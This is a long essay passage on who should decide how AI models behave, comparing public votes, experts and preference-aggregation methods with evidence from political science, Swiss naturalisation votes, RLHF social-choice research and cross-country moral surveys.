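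Another colleague knows the correct figures but counts one deliberate poisoning as heavily as 30 accidental ones. Her total is −10, so she also wants a refusal, and no hospital record could show she is wrong. A fourth person thinks a company must never help anyone harm themselves, however many accidents that help would prevent. He disagrees with the others at the third step, because he doesn't think the reasons should be added up.

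If a pollster asked only whether the assistant should answer, all three people who want a refusal would give the same response. To find out how much of the opposition comes from a mistake, the pollster would also have to ask how many poisonings people expect.

Many people might well get that number wrong. Caplan thinks there is convincing evidence that the public has systematically biased beliefs about toxicology and cancer, and cites Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic's comparison of lay and expert judgements of chemical risks. But toxicologists and doctors are the people best placed to correct such beliefs. An engineer who trains language models may know no more about overdoses than the person asking.

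Users may also know some of the relevant facts better than anyone else. A parent knows, for example, whether "ask your pharmacist" is useful advice at two in the morning. Steingrüber and Baum consider the argument that people who help choose an AI system's rules will be better off, because they know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum warn that supporters of this argument must also explain cases where people seem to vote against their own interests. They add that it is easier to show that people would be better off in one particular case than that they typically would be.

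### Reasons to think the evidence carries over

Most of the questions a behaviour document must settle are like the painkiller request, in that they mix facts and values. Whether a model should warn someone about an angry e-mail depends partly on how often people regret sending one, and whether it should spend money without asking depends partly on how often it misreads an order. A public that is wrong about the facts could therefore choose the wrong rule even if its values were sound. For example, people who underestimate how long a model can work alone may see no need for a rule about supervising it.

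Political scientists have tested whether information changes what people want. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) simulated how a fully informed public would have answered policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. He found that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because people know little about politics on average and some groups know less than others.

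Caplan cites a later book by Althaus, which found that political awareness generally moves all demographic groups in the same direction. For example, better-informed people are more supportive of free-market policies at every income level. This makes it less likely that the informed hold these views only because they are richer. But the simulation has the same weakness as Brennan's enlightened-preference voting, since informed people may differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

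Randomised experiments avoid this weakness because chance decides who receives a fact. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used both experiments and ordinary survey analysis. He found that many Americans hold political views they would not hold if they knew specific facts, such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid.

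Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge do not adequately capture the effect of specific facts. This should worry a company that relies on its staff's education, because an employee who would do well in any general quiz may still have the wrong figure for poisonings. A bus driver who has just read the correct figure can use it without a degree.

The painkiller example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 70% of the public believe there are 15 deliberate poisonings, and the rest know there are 2. Suppose also that 80% consider a deliberate poisoning as bad as five accidental ones, the other 20% consider it as bad as 30, and people's values are unrelated to their mistakes. Then 76% want the assistant to refuse, but only 20% would if everyone learned the correct figure.

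Caplan's theory of rational irrationality, that people indulge appealing beliefs when being wrong does them little harm, applies to values as well as economics. A voter loses as little by being wrong about how much privacy matters as by being wrong about tariffs. Caplan adds that people want beliefs that give their lives meaning and strengthen their ties to friends and family, and moral beliefs do this at least as well as economic ones. For example, people might support an AI refusing to discuss overdoses because it sounds compassionate, without asking how the refusal affects someone who has taken too much by accident.

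Friedman gave a reason to doubt this argument. Caplan's clearest example of a subject where false beliefs do people very little harm was religion. Friedman replied that a believer who expects damnation has the strongest possible incentive to get religion right. Yet because religions contradict one another, most believers must be wrong. People who badly want the truth can still miss it, so widespread moral error would not show that people had been careless.

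The incentives are not obviously better inside an AI company. An ethicist who gives deliberate poisonings too little weight doesn't suffer from them herself. She has more reason than a voter to think carefully, because she has far more influence and a scandal could damage her career. But people who were refused an answer seldom make the news, so she would probably hear about harmful answers much more often than needless refusals.

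### Reasons to think it does not

Most experiments that correct people's beliefs have found smaller effects than Gilens did. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) told Americans the true size of the immigrant population, but attitudes towards immigrants did not change. Lawrence and Sides (2014) gave people correct statistics about the country's racial make-up, incomes, education, unemployment and poverty, but their views on affirmative action and aid to the poor stayed the same.

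One explanation is that people resist facts they don't like. If only a quarter of the mistaken people in the painkiller example accepted the correct figure, 62% would still want a refusal. Another explanation, close to Wittman's objection to Caplan, is that people's attitudes never depended on the fact in question. If so, the public's false belief does not distort its choice of policy, but correcting that belief will not lead the public to agree with the experts.

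Evidence that people are wrong about AI therefore does not show that they would choose different rules if they knew the facts. To test this for a particular rule, researchers could ask a random half of a sample whether the assistant should answer the painkiller question, and ask the other half after giving them the best available estimate of its effects. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much not knowing the estimate had affected people's choice.

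None of this shows whether people give the wrong weight to things that matter. Caplan could treat economists as a benchmark for the public because they largely agreed with one another on the questions he used. Moral philosophers also agree on some things, such as the wrongness of torturing people for fun, but the public mostly agrees with them on those. On contested questions, such as how far to limit an adult's freedom for her own protection, philosophers are divided too.

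Knowing about AI does not make up for the missing benchmark, because technical skill gives no special insight into whether one deliberate poisoning is as bad as five accidental ones or thirty. Estlund accepts that some people are wiser than others about such questions, but doubts that any publicly available criterion can identify them. If he is right, a company might employ wise people but could not show this to outsiders.

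### What a moral realist and an anti-realist would say

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks. If so, there may be a correct weight to give a deliberate poisoning, or at least a limited range of acceptable weights, and a whole public can get it wrong. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a realist would say they were mistaken, much like someone who gets the size of the foreign aid budget wrong. On this view, systematic moral bias is possible, so Caplan's argument could in principle apply to values as well as facts.

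But realism alone does not settle who is closer to the truth. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum point out that supporters of expert rule may be able to use the theorem too, by letting only experts vote.

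Suppose that 25 ethicists each have a 60% chance of being right about a moral question. Their majority will be right about 85% of the time. A majority of 1,001 ordinary people who each have a 52% chance will be right about 90% of the time, but if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 48%, that falls to about 10%. A realist would need to know these chances to choose between the two groups, and there is no list of correct moral answers from which to calculate them. These figures also assume that people judge independently, and ethicists who trained in the same few departments may not.

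Even if a realist could identify the better judges, it wouldn't follow that those judges should be in charge. Estlund calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. Caplan answers that knowing best is still a better reason for being in charge than having more supporters. His answer is more persuasive when both sides can check who knows best.

An anti-realist denies that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. She would say that giving a deliberate poisoning a weight of 30 is a personal commitment, and that the weight cannot be false in the way an estimate of the number of poisonings can. Caplan's evidence would then apply to the second column of the table but not the third.

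A trained ethicist could still criticise the public, because people can go wrong by their own standards. The colleague who wrongly expected 15 deliberate poisonings made this kind of mistake, as would someone who wanted the assistant to refuse to give information but was happy for every packet to carry it. The ethicist may be good at noticing such inconsistencies, and therefore a useful adviser, but on this view she has no moral knowledge that would justify replacing other people's commitments with her own.

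However, anti-realism does not prove that the public should decide. The claim that everyone deserves an equal say is also a moral claim, so an anti-realist can't present it as a fact the companies have overlooked. She can only support it and try to persuade them to do the same.

### Citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means

A realist and an anti-realist could both support a system that corrects the public's factual mistakes and leaves the moral choices to the public. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended such a division, in which citizens choose the aims of their society and legislators, with the help of experts, work out how to achieve them. Values-only voting, which Brennan ranked fifth of his eight systems, gives bureaucrats a role similar to that of Christiano's legislators.

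The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, proposes to "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He thinks governments often adopt harmful policies because they ignore people who know better. But he would not simply put today's experts in charge, since they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. His alternative works as follows:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which could combine national income with things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment.
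2. When somebody proposes a policy, speculators bet on how high the measure will be if the government adopts it, and on how high it will be if the government does not.
3. If the market clearly estimates that welfare will be higher with the policy, the policy becomes law.
4. The organisers cancel the bets about the option that the government did not choose. They settle the others once officials have measured welfare.

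Under this system, poorly informed people either stay out of the market or eventually lose their money. Hanson cites several cases where markets have forecast well. Orange juice futures prices, for example, improved on the government's weather forecasts in Florida. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) develops the idea further in an academic journal. It considers thirty-three design issues and ends with a more specific design that responds to them.

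A company could try this with the painkiller rule. Representatives of the public would decide how much weight to give each kind of poisoning and the claim to know, and speculators would bet on the resulting score under each rule. Anyone who expected 15 deliberate poisonings could bet on it. But the organisers can't pay the winners until somebody measures the outcome, and nobody finds out what happens to an anonymous user after the conversation ends. The company could use different rules in different regions and compare hospital admissions. Even then, a few dozen poisonings among 100,000 people would be hard to separate from ordinary variation.

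### Where the division breaks down

Aims that everybody can accept are usually too vague to settle a dispute. OpenAI's five values include minimising harm and strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves. All four people in the painkiller example could vote for both and still disagree, because they differ on how much of one to give up for the other. The public's vote would settle anything only if the public also decided that tradeoff. It would have to decide it separately for many subjects, since a tradeoff that suits painkillers may not suit financial advice or questions about abortion. If staff decide the tradeoffs, they are choosing the values, even if they describe their work as implementation.

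The choice of means also involves values. An assistant could ask for proof of age before it answers, ask why the user wants to know, or give the answer with a helpline number. Experts might be able to estimate how many poisonings each method would prevent. But proof of age ends anonymity, and a frightened person may take "Why do you want to know?" as an accusation. Citizens who had voted only on the aim of preventing harm would have had no say in which method was used.

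This resembles Méndez's objection that the well-informed would not know how other people want policies carried out. Gibbons replies that she offers no further argument for why such preferences matter to policymaking, and that carrying out a policy successfully takes factual knowledge that ill-informed citizens lack. He adds that predicting a policy's effects is very hard even for experts.

His reply works better for a tax law than for a chatbot. A tax can raise the intended amount even if everybody dislikes the tax form. But a frightened user who finds the assistant's manner insulting may close the window before she reaches the warning signs, so her preferences about manner directly affect whether the answer works. Gibbons also says it is an empirical question how far elites' preferences differ from those of other citizens. A company could investigate this by showing staff and users the same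 draft answers.

People may also change their aims when they learn the downsides of achieving them. The man who wanted the company never to help anyone harm themselves might relax his rule on hearing that it would allow 40 accidental poisonings, or he might keep it. If citizens had to fix their aims before the experts estimated the consequences, he could not reconsider.

Some rules avoid these difficulties. Stating a false dose is wrong under any of the four people's values, so Kazeev and Phan's floor of accuracy and honesty can forbid it without anyone having to make trade-offs. But the floor does not settle whether the assistant should answer at all.

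Steingrüber and Baum suggest other ways to share the work besides dividing aims from means. Experts could decide some cases, such as biological weapons, and the public others, such as painkillers. They could also take different steps in the same decision. Doctors could estimate the poisonings, and a group of citizens could look at those estimates and set the weights. Staff would then draft the rule and show the group which answers it produces, so the group could revise the weights if the answers looked wrong. This would keep the public involved in the details but take much more of its time.

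Another suggestion is to let the public propose reasons and give experts a veto over particular ones. If people wanted the assistant to refuse because they believed the painkiller was addictive, and it was not, a pharmacologist could strike out that reason. She would not be allowed to strike out the claim that adults are entitled to know about their own medicines. To enforce that limit, somebody would have to decide in advance which reasons rest on facts, and people may disagree about that too.

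## Minorities and future people under majority and expert decision

Even a fully informed public can choose a rule that helps most people a little and harms a few people a lot. Suppose a company asks the 1,000 users of its telephone assistant whether the assistant should hang up after three seconds of silence. Hanging up keeps the lines free, which benefits 900 users by 1 unit each. The other 100 have a stammer and often can't get their request out in time, so they lose 20 units each. If everyone votes for what suits them, the rule passes by 90% to 10%. The gains total 900 units and the losses 2,000, so the users as a group are 1,100 units worse off.

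Almost any concern for other people would defeat this rule. A voter in the majority who cares about a stranger's unit only a thousandth as much as her own would vote against it. She gains 1 unit, but everyone else loses a total of 1,101 units, which counts as 1.101 units to her. If Caplan is right that most voters want what is best for society, the stammerers are more at risk from well-meaning voters who never think about stammering than from selfish voters.

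A small group can overlook minorities just as easily. A random panel of 12 will have no member of a 10% minority 28% of the time (0.9^12). With 25 members, the figure falls to 7%. A company's own team could be even more likely to leave a minority out. If only 3% of its staff had a stammer, a team of 12 drawn at random from the staff would have nobody with one 69% of the time. Even when a panel of 12 includes one such person, the others can outvote her 11 to 1, though she can at least tell them what a three-second limit is like.

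### Swiss votes on citizenship

Switzerland provides unusually good evidence on how voters treat a minority, because many of its municipalities once let residents vote on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) studied the descriptions of applicants that voters received before these referendums, and found that country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than otherwise similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

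This shows that voters discriminated, but not that anyone else would have decided differently. Two rulings by the Swiss Federal Court made a comparison possible. In 2003 it ruled that municipalities could not decide applications by secret ballot, because a rejected applicant has a right to appeal and voters in a secret ballot give no reasons. In 2004 a second ruling cast doubt on votes by show of hands at citizens' assemblies too. Several cantons then changed their laws, and about 600 municipalities had to pass the decision to their elected councils.

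Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, used records from 1,360 municipalities for 1991 to 2009 to compare each municipality with itself before and after the switch from popular votes to councils, allowing for national trends. Under popular votes, municipalities naturalised an average of 2% of eligible foreigners each year. The switch raised this by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%. They estimate that about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens in these municipalities over five years without it.

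Better applicants can't explain the jump. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so the people the first councils judged had applied before anyone knew councils would decide. In the five years before the change, naturalisation rates in the switching municipalities had followed the same trend as elsewhere. Hainmueller and Hangartner also checked immigrants married to Swiss citizens, whose applications go to a federal office, and found that their naturalisation rate did not change when the municipality switched.

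The councillors may have been no more tolerant than the voters who elected them. Hainmueller and Hangartner think they behaved differently mainly because they had to give reasons for a rejection, which a court could examine. Of 37 municipal secretaries who suggested explanations in interviews, 25 said the duty to justify a rejection played a major role. The switch made the most difference for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, and in places where the main anti-immigration party was strong. It made almost no difference where that party was weak. After a year with many successful appeals, councils approved more applicants, while voters did not react to appeals. Hainmueller and Hangartner had no direct data on local politicians' opinions, so their explanation is less certain than the 60% figure.

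Swiss councils are elected bodies, not panels of experts, so the study does not show that experts treat minorities better than voters do. The closest comparison is with a few municipalities where appointed commissions decided. Their rates were half a percentage point higher than the councils', but the margin of error was larger than that, and many commissioners were politicians or ordinary citizens.

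The study does suggest that a duty to give reasons, with a court to check them, protects minorities from prejudiced decision-makers. AI companies partly meet this condition when they publish a behaviour document and explain it. But if an assistant keeps cutting off a person with a stammer, that person will usually have no independent body to appeal to. A company could create such a body without putting its rules to a vote, and a public assembly could also work under a duty to give reasons.

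### The dispute over American ballot measures

American ballot measures are a closer comparison than the Swiss votes, because people voting on an AI system's behaviour would be choosing general rules rather than judging named individuals. In *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, Gamble (1997) examined more than thirty years of these measures in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the citizens' initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

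Those numbers are striking, but they have no comparison group. Legislatures might have passed the same restrictions, and campaigners may pay to collect signatures for a restriction only when they expect to win. Donald Haider-Markel, Alana Querze and Kara Lindaman (2007) compared popular votes on gay rights with state legislatures' decisions. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (Donovan and Tolbert, 2013) reports that they found gay and lesbian people lost more popular votes than they won, but that state legislatures also decided against them most of the time.

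*Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2011) follows anti-minority proposals in all 50 states from 1995 to 2004. It includes ordinary bills as well as ballot measures, since legislators may act differently when they know that campaigners could take a proposal directly to voters. States with direct democracy were more likely to pass such proposals, but they also differ from the other states in many ways. Hainmueller and Hangartner point out, for example, that the initiative is much less common in the South, which has its own history of racial policy. The Swiss study avoids this problem because the courts forced the change on municipalities.

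Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, asked how often minority voters in California get what they vote for. They used exit polls from 1978 to 2000, with about 195,000 reported votes on 51 propositions. Most Latino, Asian American and African American voters were on the winning side across all the propositions, and also on the issues they said they cared about most. Latinos regularly lost on measures aimed at racial or ethnic minorities, but these made up less than 5% of the total.

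This counts every proposition equally, which can hide the kind of harm in the telephone example. A family that wins nineteen votes on bonds and taxes and loses one on whether its children may receive public services has won 95% of the time but may still be much worse off. Minorities also disagree among themselves. Nearly 40% of Latino voters supported the 1998 measure that dismantled bilingual education, so a company can't assume that one panel member speaks for her whole group.

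The economist John Matsusaka, who heads an institute that studies direct democracy, thinks critics exaggerate the danger. Matsusaka (2025) calls the evidence "limited and mixed" and notes that a majority can also oppress people through its representatives. He had earlier pointed out that legislatures passed most of the South's segregation laws and that elected politicians interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Voters have also protected rights that other institutions took away. Murray and Shaw (2026) describe how Americans have used ballot measures to secure abortion rights, and treat this as a challenge to institutions that failed to reflect what most people wanted.

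Differences between minorities may explain some of the disagreement. Vatter and Danaci (2010), in *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?*, found that the effect of Swiss referendums on a minority depends heavily on how well integrated it is and whether the majority sees it as alien. On this evidence, people with a stammer, who have relatives and colleagues throughout the majority, would probably fare better in a vote on AI rules than asylum seekers or prisoners.

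Holding a public vote on a question about a minority can also harm that minority. Donovan and Tolbert used existing surveys that had questioned the same people before and after the 2004 campaigns over same-sex marriage. Religious people in states that voted on marriage felt less warmly towards gay and lesbian people afterwards, whatever the policy outcome. A company that held a public vote on how its model should talk about a vulnerable group might therefore make that group's position worse even if the group won.

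None of this research compares voters with professional experts, and experts have also mistreated minorities. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. The evidence against popular votes supports letting elected councils and courts decide more directly than it supports letting company staff decide, though defenders of the companies can still cite it.

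### What happens to a minority when training averages preferences

Training a model on raters' choices can reproduce the result of a majority vote. A rater's choice between two answers shows which one she prefers but not how much it matters to her. The usual statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, scores the answers so that the difference between two scores reflects how often raters choose one over the other. If 90% of raters choose the assistant that hangs up, it scores about 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 90 ÷ 10). Training then pushes the model towards the higher score and can make it hang up almost every time.

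Raters' choices partly reveal how strong their preferences are if they choose more carelessly when little is at stake. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who gains 1 unit from hanging up would choose it about 73% of the time, while a person who loses 20 would almost never choose it. Support among the 1,000 users therefore falls from 90% to 66%, so the minority's strong feelings have some effect, but the harmful rule still wins.

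Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied this problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit users could have had to the average benefit they get from the trained model. Standard training on ratings has roughly twice the distortion of an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, even under favourable conditions, and can have unlimited distortion under others. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no rival would beat in a majority of comparisons. This helps when there are many options and opinions, but with only two options it picks the one the majority prefers, so the telephone assistant would still hang up.

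Other rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, give more weight to the minority. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method scores answers separately for different groups and trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. They reported that it raised success rates for minority groups by over 33% without making results worse for the majority. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Daniel Halpern and colleagues instead propose using several scoring systems, each of which produces its own version of the model. For any two answers, the share of scoring systems that favour one should match the share of raters who do.

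| Rule | What it compares in the telephone example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of comparisons | 90% against 10% | Hang up |
| Total gains and losses | A net loss of 1,100 | Wait |
| Worst-off group | A loss of 20 each, against no loss | Wait |
| Matching shares | Nine scoring systems in ten favour hanging up | Some versions wait |

Each alternative has a drawback. Adding up gains and losses requires somebody to measure them, and people can exaggerate their losses to get their way. The worst-off rule would block a change that gave 999 people 20 units each and took one unit from another person. Matching shares helps people with a stammer only if they get the version that waits. If the company assigned versions at random, nine in ten people with a stammer would get the wrong one, so it would do better to let users choose.

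Letting each user choose works well for a pause on the telephone, because one caller's setting barely affects anybody else. It doesn't help when a model screens job applications or describes a religious minority to other people. The company then has to pick one of these rules or a similar one. Its engineers can't make that choice on technical grounds, because the choice determines how much a large loss to a few people counts against a small gain to many.

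### Whether voters neglect the future

People not yet born can't vote, rate answers or sit on a panel, so they depend entirely on how much the living care about them. Evidence from disaster policy suggests that voters give politicians little reason to prepare for the future. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

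A president who wants votes therefore has more to gain from paying for relief after a flood than from preventing one. Voters may care about future floods and still not reward prevention, because relief payments are easy to see and most people never learn which disasters were prevented. AI safeguards would have the same problem, because the public wouldn't see an attack that a safeguard had prevented.

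Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested the reasons more directly in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), using a survey experiment that varied how soon a policy would deliver its benefits. Support fell when the benefits came later. People mostly doubted that the policy would work as promised over a long period, or that future politicians would keep to it. The experiment gave little sign that impatience caused the drop.

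Present bias means giving later effects less weight than can be justified, so voters who give less weight to a benefit because it may never arrive are not necessarily biased. Suppose a company's safeguard would make people 40 units worse off now and 100 units better off in ten years, if the company still has it then. A voter who thinks there is a 30% chance of that should expect a benefit of only 30 units and vote against the safeguard, even if she cares about the future as much as the present. If a binding law raised the chance to 60%, she should expect 60 units and vote for it.

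### Who is in more of a hurry over AI

A defender of experts could argue that people who don't face elections can be patient. Parliaments let independent central banks set interest rates partly for this reason, since a politician may want cheap credit before an election and leave the inflation until afterwards. AI companies don't face elections, but their investors, customers and rivals can punish a delay within months.

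Anthropic's pause commitment shows how strong this pressure can be. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A voter who doubts long-term promises could reasonably see this as a reason to keep doubting them.

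Refusing to pause alone would not necessarily show that Anthropic's leaders care less about the future than they did before. Suppose a company loses 5 units by pausing, and the pause prevents 100 units of future harm if every company joins in but only 2 if the others carry on. A company that counted future harm in full would join a general pause but refuse to pause alone. If the others carried on, it would behave the same as a company that ignored the future, even if all its staff were patient people. People harmed later would be no better off because the harm was unintended, and a rule that bound all the companies would help them more than hiring people with more foresight.

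Some employees want their industry to think about its speed. Staff discussed this in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and others have resigned or donated to candidates who favour regulation. But staff who worry about the pace don't control it, so their views are a poor guide to what their employers will do.

In polls, most Americans have fairly consistently favored caution over speed in AI development. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. When Gallup polled adults in 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a poll published the same year by the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning group, 64% thought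 either that nobody should ever build superhuman AI or that nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable.

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. Support might fall if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug, as support for a higher minimum wage did when Gallup mentioned lost jobs. Wanting a slowdown also does not prove concern for later generations. A translator may want one because she fears losing her job next year, and people fifty years from now might wish that a useful medicine had arrived sooner.

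The companies' actions on the pace of development still look more present-biased than the public's stated views. Delay hurts the companies immediately, while most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. For the everyday behaviour of models, the public may be the more present-biased group. Raters tend to reward answers that please them at the time, and a user in a hurry may switch off a check that would have protected her later. Staff who think about a model's effects over several years could well choose better defaults than a quick poll would.

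Jacobs and Matthews's method could test both suspicions. Researchers could offer company staff and a random sample of the public the same safeguard. It would make every answer two seconds slower from today and prevent a stated amount of harm. Some people in each group would read that the benefit starts next year, and others that it starts in twenty years. A second version would add that the law guarantees the safeguard for the whole period. If the longer delay reduced support more among staff than among the public, even with the guarantee, staff would be the more impatient group. If the guarantee removed most of the drop in public support, the public's apparent short-sightedness would be mostly distrust.

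## National publics deciding for AI systems used worldwide

If Americans voted on how ChatGPT should behave, most of the people affected would have no vote. Nearly 90% of ChatGPT's users are outside the United States and Canada, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users in total. More than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

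A vote in any country other than the United States would leave out even more people. The United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude use, according to Anthropic's *Geography*. India, the second-largest market, had 5.8% in November 2025, according to a later Anthropic brief.

Letting one country's public decide for an AI system used worldwide can harm people abroad when their interests conflict with those of people at home. It does them no harm where everyone wants the same thing, such as correct arithmetic. Suppose a company has a fixed budget for finding errors in its model's medical advice. Compared with spreading the money across all languages, testing only in the home country's language prevents 300 more injuries at home, but 800 more people abroad are harmed. Voters at home have a reason to prefer testing only in their own language, and people abroad can't vote against it.

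### Parochial bias and loyalty

Parochial bias means favoring the interests of one's own nation or group over outsiders' interests more than anyone can justify. It differs from Caplan's anti-foreign bias, which is a mistaken belief about how foreigners affect one's own economy. A person with parochial bias could know exactly how much a policy hurts foreigners and still give that harm little weight.

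In *Confusion of Group Interest and Self-Interest in Parochial Cooperation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2001) studied why people make sacrifices for their group when outsiders lose as much as the group gains. Suppose a woman gives $100 to a campaign that wins $2 for each of the 100 people in her group, including her, and costs each of 100 outsiders $2. The group's gains and the outsiders' losses cancel out, and she is $98 worse off. Baron found that people make such sacrifices partly because they wrongly think they come out ahead, which he calls the self-interest illusion. When he had people calculate all the gains and losses, the illusion weakened and they sacrificed less. A company could likewise show voters the effects at home and abroad before they choose.

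National loyalty is harder to call a mistake. In *The Duty to Support Nationalistic Policies*, Baron, Ritov and Greene found that people feel obliged to back policies that favour their own country, even if they expect worse results overall once foreigners are counted. Self-interest alone did not seem to explain this, and many participants said they had an obligation to help fellow citizens first.

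Generous people do not necessarily care about foreigners. In a British survey, Kustov (2020) found that most people who gave to domestic rather than global charities were as opposed to immigration as people who gave nothing. But voters supported more immigration when the policy benefited their compatriots. A company that chose only public-spirited citizens for its panel might still get rules that neglected people abroad.

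In representative surveys in eight countries, most respondents were willing to sacrifice some of their nation's well-being to help foreigners. They were more willing to do this to protect foreigners from harm than to redistribute benefits.

In the medical example, a voter who counts one compatriot as much as *w* foreigners should choose to test only at home if *w* is above about 2.7 (800 / 300). No benchmark can establish whether 2 or 3 is the right value. But if a voter thinks a compatriot should count double, and she votes for testing only at home because she never thought about the other 800 people, she is biased by her own standard.

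The usual defence of loyalty to compatriots also fits AI systems less well than governments. Compatriots pay for the same hospitals and obey the same laws, which gives them a reason to look after one another first. A Brazilian subscriber has the same relationship with OpenAI as an American one. Americans may be entitled to spend their taxes on Americans, but they have a much weaker claim to put themselves first when they write the rules for a product that Brazilians also pay for.

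People may also overlook the harm because nobody actively inflicts it. Baron (2012) argues in *Parochialism as a result of cognitive biases* that people favour their own group especially when outsiders suffer from an omission rather than an action. Not testing a model in Hausa, a West African language, is an omission, but if the model then recommends a wrong dose, the user is in just as much danger.

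Caring about foreigners can give a voter more reason to think carefully about her vote. Suppose her vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a rule worth $1 to every user. If she counts only the 100 million users in her own country, the expected benefit of voting well is $10. If she counts a billion users worldwide, it is $100. If studying the question takes time she values at $30, only the larger benefit justifies it. This applies a general argument from Baron's *Utilitarian voting*.

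Surveys about AI rarely ask people to weigh harm at home against harm abroad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty, but a person could agree only because cooperation helps her own country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) used a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries to study support for military AI. It measured respondents' trust in major powers, but trust in a country differs from concern for its people. To measure parochial bias, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between, for example, 300 injuries at home and 800 abroad.

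### How moral judgements about machines differ by country

The best-known comparison is the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), in which visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) recounts that they made 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories, and that their preferences varied substantially between cultures.

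*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that the strength of a preference is the difference between two probabilities. If people in a country spare the young 70% of the time and the old 30%, their preference for the young is 0.4. The project's website rescales these values so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the rescaled scores for four countries.

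| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The scores rank countries against each other, so Japan's 0.00 means that its participants had the weakest preference for saving more people, not that they preferred to save fewer. If the weakest preference in the world were 0.4 and the strongest 0.6, a country at 0.4 would score 0 even though its people usually spared the larger group. Two countries at opposite ends of the ranking could therefore still give a carmaker the same instruction. The participants were also volunteers who found the website, not random samples of their countries.

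More recent surveys ask about AI in general. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint, analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples. General optimism about science and technology was the best overall predictor of thinking that AI is good for humanity, and was among the leading predictors in every country. Across eleven groups of people with similar broader values, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%, so most of the disagreement was within groups.

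Differences between countries' results can partly reflect who took part. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77.6% of Brazilian participants thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 56.4% of Germans and 49.8% of Americans. But the Brazilian participants were 39 years old on average, while the Germans were 52. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different traits. The Chinese participants were recruited through a different online platform from the others, which could also have made their answers differ.

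Countries that differ on some choices about AI may still agree on the most contested ones. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* found that Americans were more supportive than Germans of adjusting a model's answers for accuracy, safety or bias, but it found no significant difference in support for making the model promote a vision of society.

### Two majorities with opposite instructions

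Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether it is wrong for him to love another man. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries in which 96% of Nigerian adults called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 39% of Americans and 5% of Germans. If the majority in each country had the assistant give that majority's moral view, Nigerians would have it answer yes and Germans would have it answer no.

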